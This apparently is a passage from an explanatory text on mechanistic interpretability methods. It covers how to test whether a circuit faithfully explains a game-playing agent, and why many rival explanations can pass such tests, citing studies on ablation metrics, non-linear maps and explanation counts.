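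Many agents choose moves at random from their probabilities. An agent that gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 will, if it chooses twice in the same state, pick the same move only 52% of the time. Comparing the agent's probabilities with the circuit's avoids this randomness for single decisions, but comparing win rates takes many games. Suppose the agent wins 90% of its games and the circuit wins 87%. With 100 games each, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so the test can't reliably detect the gap. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 2,000 games each. Using the same starting positions and random seeds for both usually helps, at least until their games diverge.

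### An order for the tests

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and to save some evidence for after the explanation is finished:

1. Write down the behaviour, the output, the program, the replacement values and the result that would count as failure.
2. On recorded states, test the circuit's faithfulness against random circuits of the same size. Then search deliberately for removals that show it is incomplete.
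3. Run interchange tests on pairs of states for which rival programs predict different moves.
4. Stop adjusting the explanation, and repeat the tests on levels that played no part in finding it.
5. Let the circuit play those levels, with enough seeds to detect a difference that matters.
6. Use the explanation to predict a new failure or a repair, and test the prediction with a control.
7. Train new agents from different random starts, and look for the circuit with a procedure fixed beforehand.

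A level no longer counts as held out once a researcher has used it to improve the explanation. Held-out levels should also differ from the original levels in ways that matter, since testing on more first frames of Catch would never expose the column program.

Predictions made in advance guard against explanations that fit only what researchers already know. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. *Interpretability in the Wild* tests such a prediction. The circuit finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. The model's error rate was 23.4% on these sentences, compared with 0.7% normally. It was 0.4% in a control where the added sentence repeated the name that already occurred twice. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences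 without knowing the circuit, so the result supports the general explanation more than its details.

If a retrained agent lacks the circuit, the account of the first agent may still be correct, but it doesn't describe such agents in general. The Sokoban researchers tested this only partially, by looking for similar channels and kernels in four other networks.

### Why more than one explanation can pass

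Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) counted the explanations that passed their tests in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer for every input. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate programs and searched for activations that matched the programs' variables. Both programs passed the interchange tests perfectly, in 159 different placements.

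The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks.

This count is high partly because the test was weak. Méloux and colleagues required a circuit to reproduce the network's answers, but not to be complete. By that standard, the toy agent with two copies of h1 has three perfect circuits for moving right in the example state: either copy alone, or both together. Only the circuit with both copies is complete. Requiring completeness would probably rule out many of the 85 as well, but it wouldn't decide between different interpretations of the same units. An "exclusive or" network also has only four basic inputs, so there are few chances to tell explanations apart. Game agents face many more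 situations, though they also have far more units.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the match between activations and variables can be too flexible. A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers often train a map that transforms the activations, swap some of the transformed values, and transform the result back. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any reversible function, every program that solves the task can match every network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

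- the possible inputs can be listed;
- each layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- some activation in each layer can produce any desired output;
- the network has room for the program's steps in the right order.

Such a map can work like an enormous lookup table that identifies the input, computes what the program would do, and supplies activations that produce that answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

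Using a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues matched a program for the two-names task to language models with random weights, with an interchange accuracy of up to 100%. They also matched it to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

Because the toy agent's hidden layer loses information, no map can make all of the column program's predictions come true. The activations are h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 both when the ball is in column 4 and the paddle in column 3, and when the ball is in column 1 and the paddle in column 0. If the donor's ball is in column 2, the column program predicts "left" for the first base state and "right" for the second. A swap must have the same effect on identical activations, so it can't produce both. A layer that kept the ball and paddle separately would not rule out such a map in this way.

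Even with a fixed circuit and no map, the score depends on how the ablation is done. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices an experimenter has to make, including what to remove and what to replace it with. They tested the GPT-2 circuit that had scored 87%. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, at the positions in the text that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with values from other sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.

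The averaging method also mattered. Suppose the whole network scores 4 and 1 on two inputs, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the network's total gives 5/5 = 100%. Averaging the percentages for each input, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit doesn't match the network on either input.

When a part supplies a constant, as in InterpBench, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. In one compiled network that Miller and colleagues tested, a connection carries the position of each letter, which is the same for every text. This connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. The same is true of the toy agent's constant 0.5 for staying.

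### How to narrow the choice

Miller and colleagues' result is the easiest to address. One ablation is used to find everything the agent needs in order to move, and the other to find what makes its moves differ between states, so a researcher can choose which to study and report the method. Their result doesn't make every circuit equally good. When they matched the ablation used in the search to the one that defined the correct circuit, three search methods recovered the compiled circuits perfectly.

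The usual response to the problem with flexible maps is to allow only linear ones, as Muratore and Mathis do. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the language model learned the task, while a flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, and some networks may not store variables linearly. Another check is to test the map on new data. The flexible map failed on test sentences that had no names in common with the training sentences. For a game agent, the map should work on new levels and fail on an untrained copy of the network.

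The weights can rule out an explanation that passes every swap in a limited set of states. The column program passes every swap in first frames, but h1 has a weight of −1 on the paddle's column, so the unit can't be carrying only the ball's column. *Interpretability in the Wild* left some checks of this kind undone for lack of time. In the Sokoban agent, the kernels that extend a path provide evidence of how the plan grows that a probe or a swap could not, but weights don't show what a variable means.

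Méloux and colleagues consider whether a single explanation is necessary. Several explanations may be enough for practical purposes if they predict the agent's behaviour and allow people to control it. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would settle which explanation is right, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different mechanism. But having several explanations is enough only where they agree. If two of them predict different moves on a new level, someone who relies on the agent there needs to know which is right.

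*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers another reply, which is to treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks without naming their mechanisms, the method makes altered copies of each by changing parts outside its circuit. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own altered copy more than those of the other network. The score is near 0 if the copy is always closer, and near 1 if the copy and the other network are equally likely to be closer.

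The researchers tested this with six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries, and the researchers trained 100 networks to implement each program. Networks implementing the same program scored high with one another. Networks implementing different sorting programs scored 0.43 with one another on average, but 0.01 with those implementing counting programs. On the two-names task, GPT-2 models and another family of language models scored high within each family and 0.13 across families, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

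This comparison could help with retrained game agents, whose channels researchers would otherwise have to label by hand. But researchers must first know which parts lie outside each circuit, and a mistake there would affect the comparison. They also can't tell from a high score what the shared mechanism is.

The definition settles some of the toy agent's ambiguities. The "direction" and "difference" programs are both true of the agent, but they are not equivalent, because a network that stored only the direction to move would fit the first and not the second. "Direction" is the less detailed account. "Distance to the ball" and "moves still to make" are equivalent in Catch, because every network that implements one there also implements the other.
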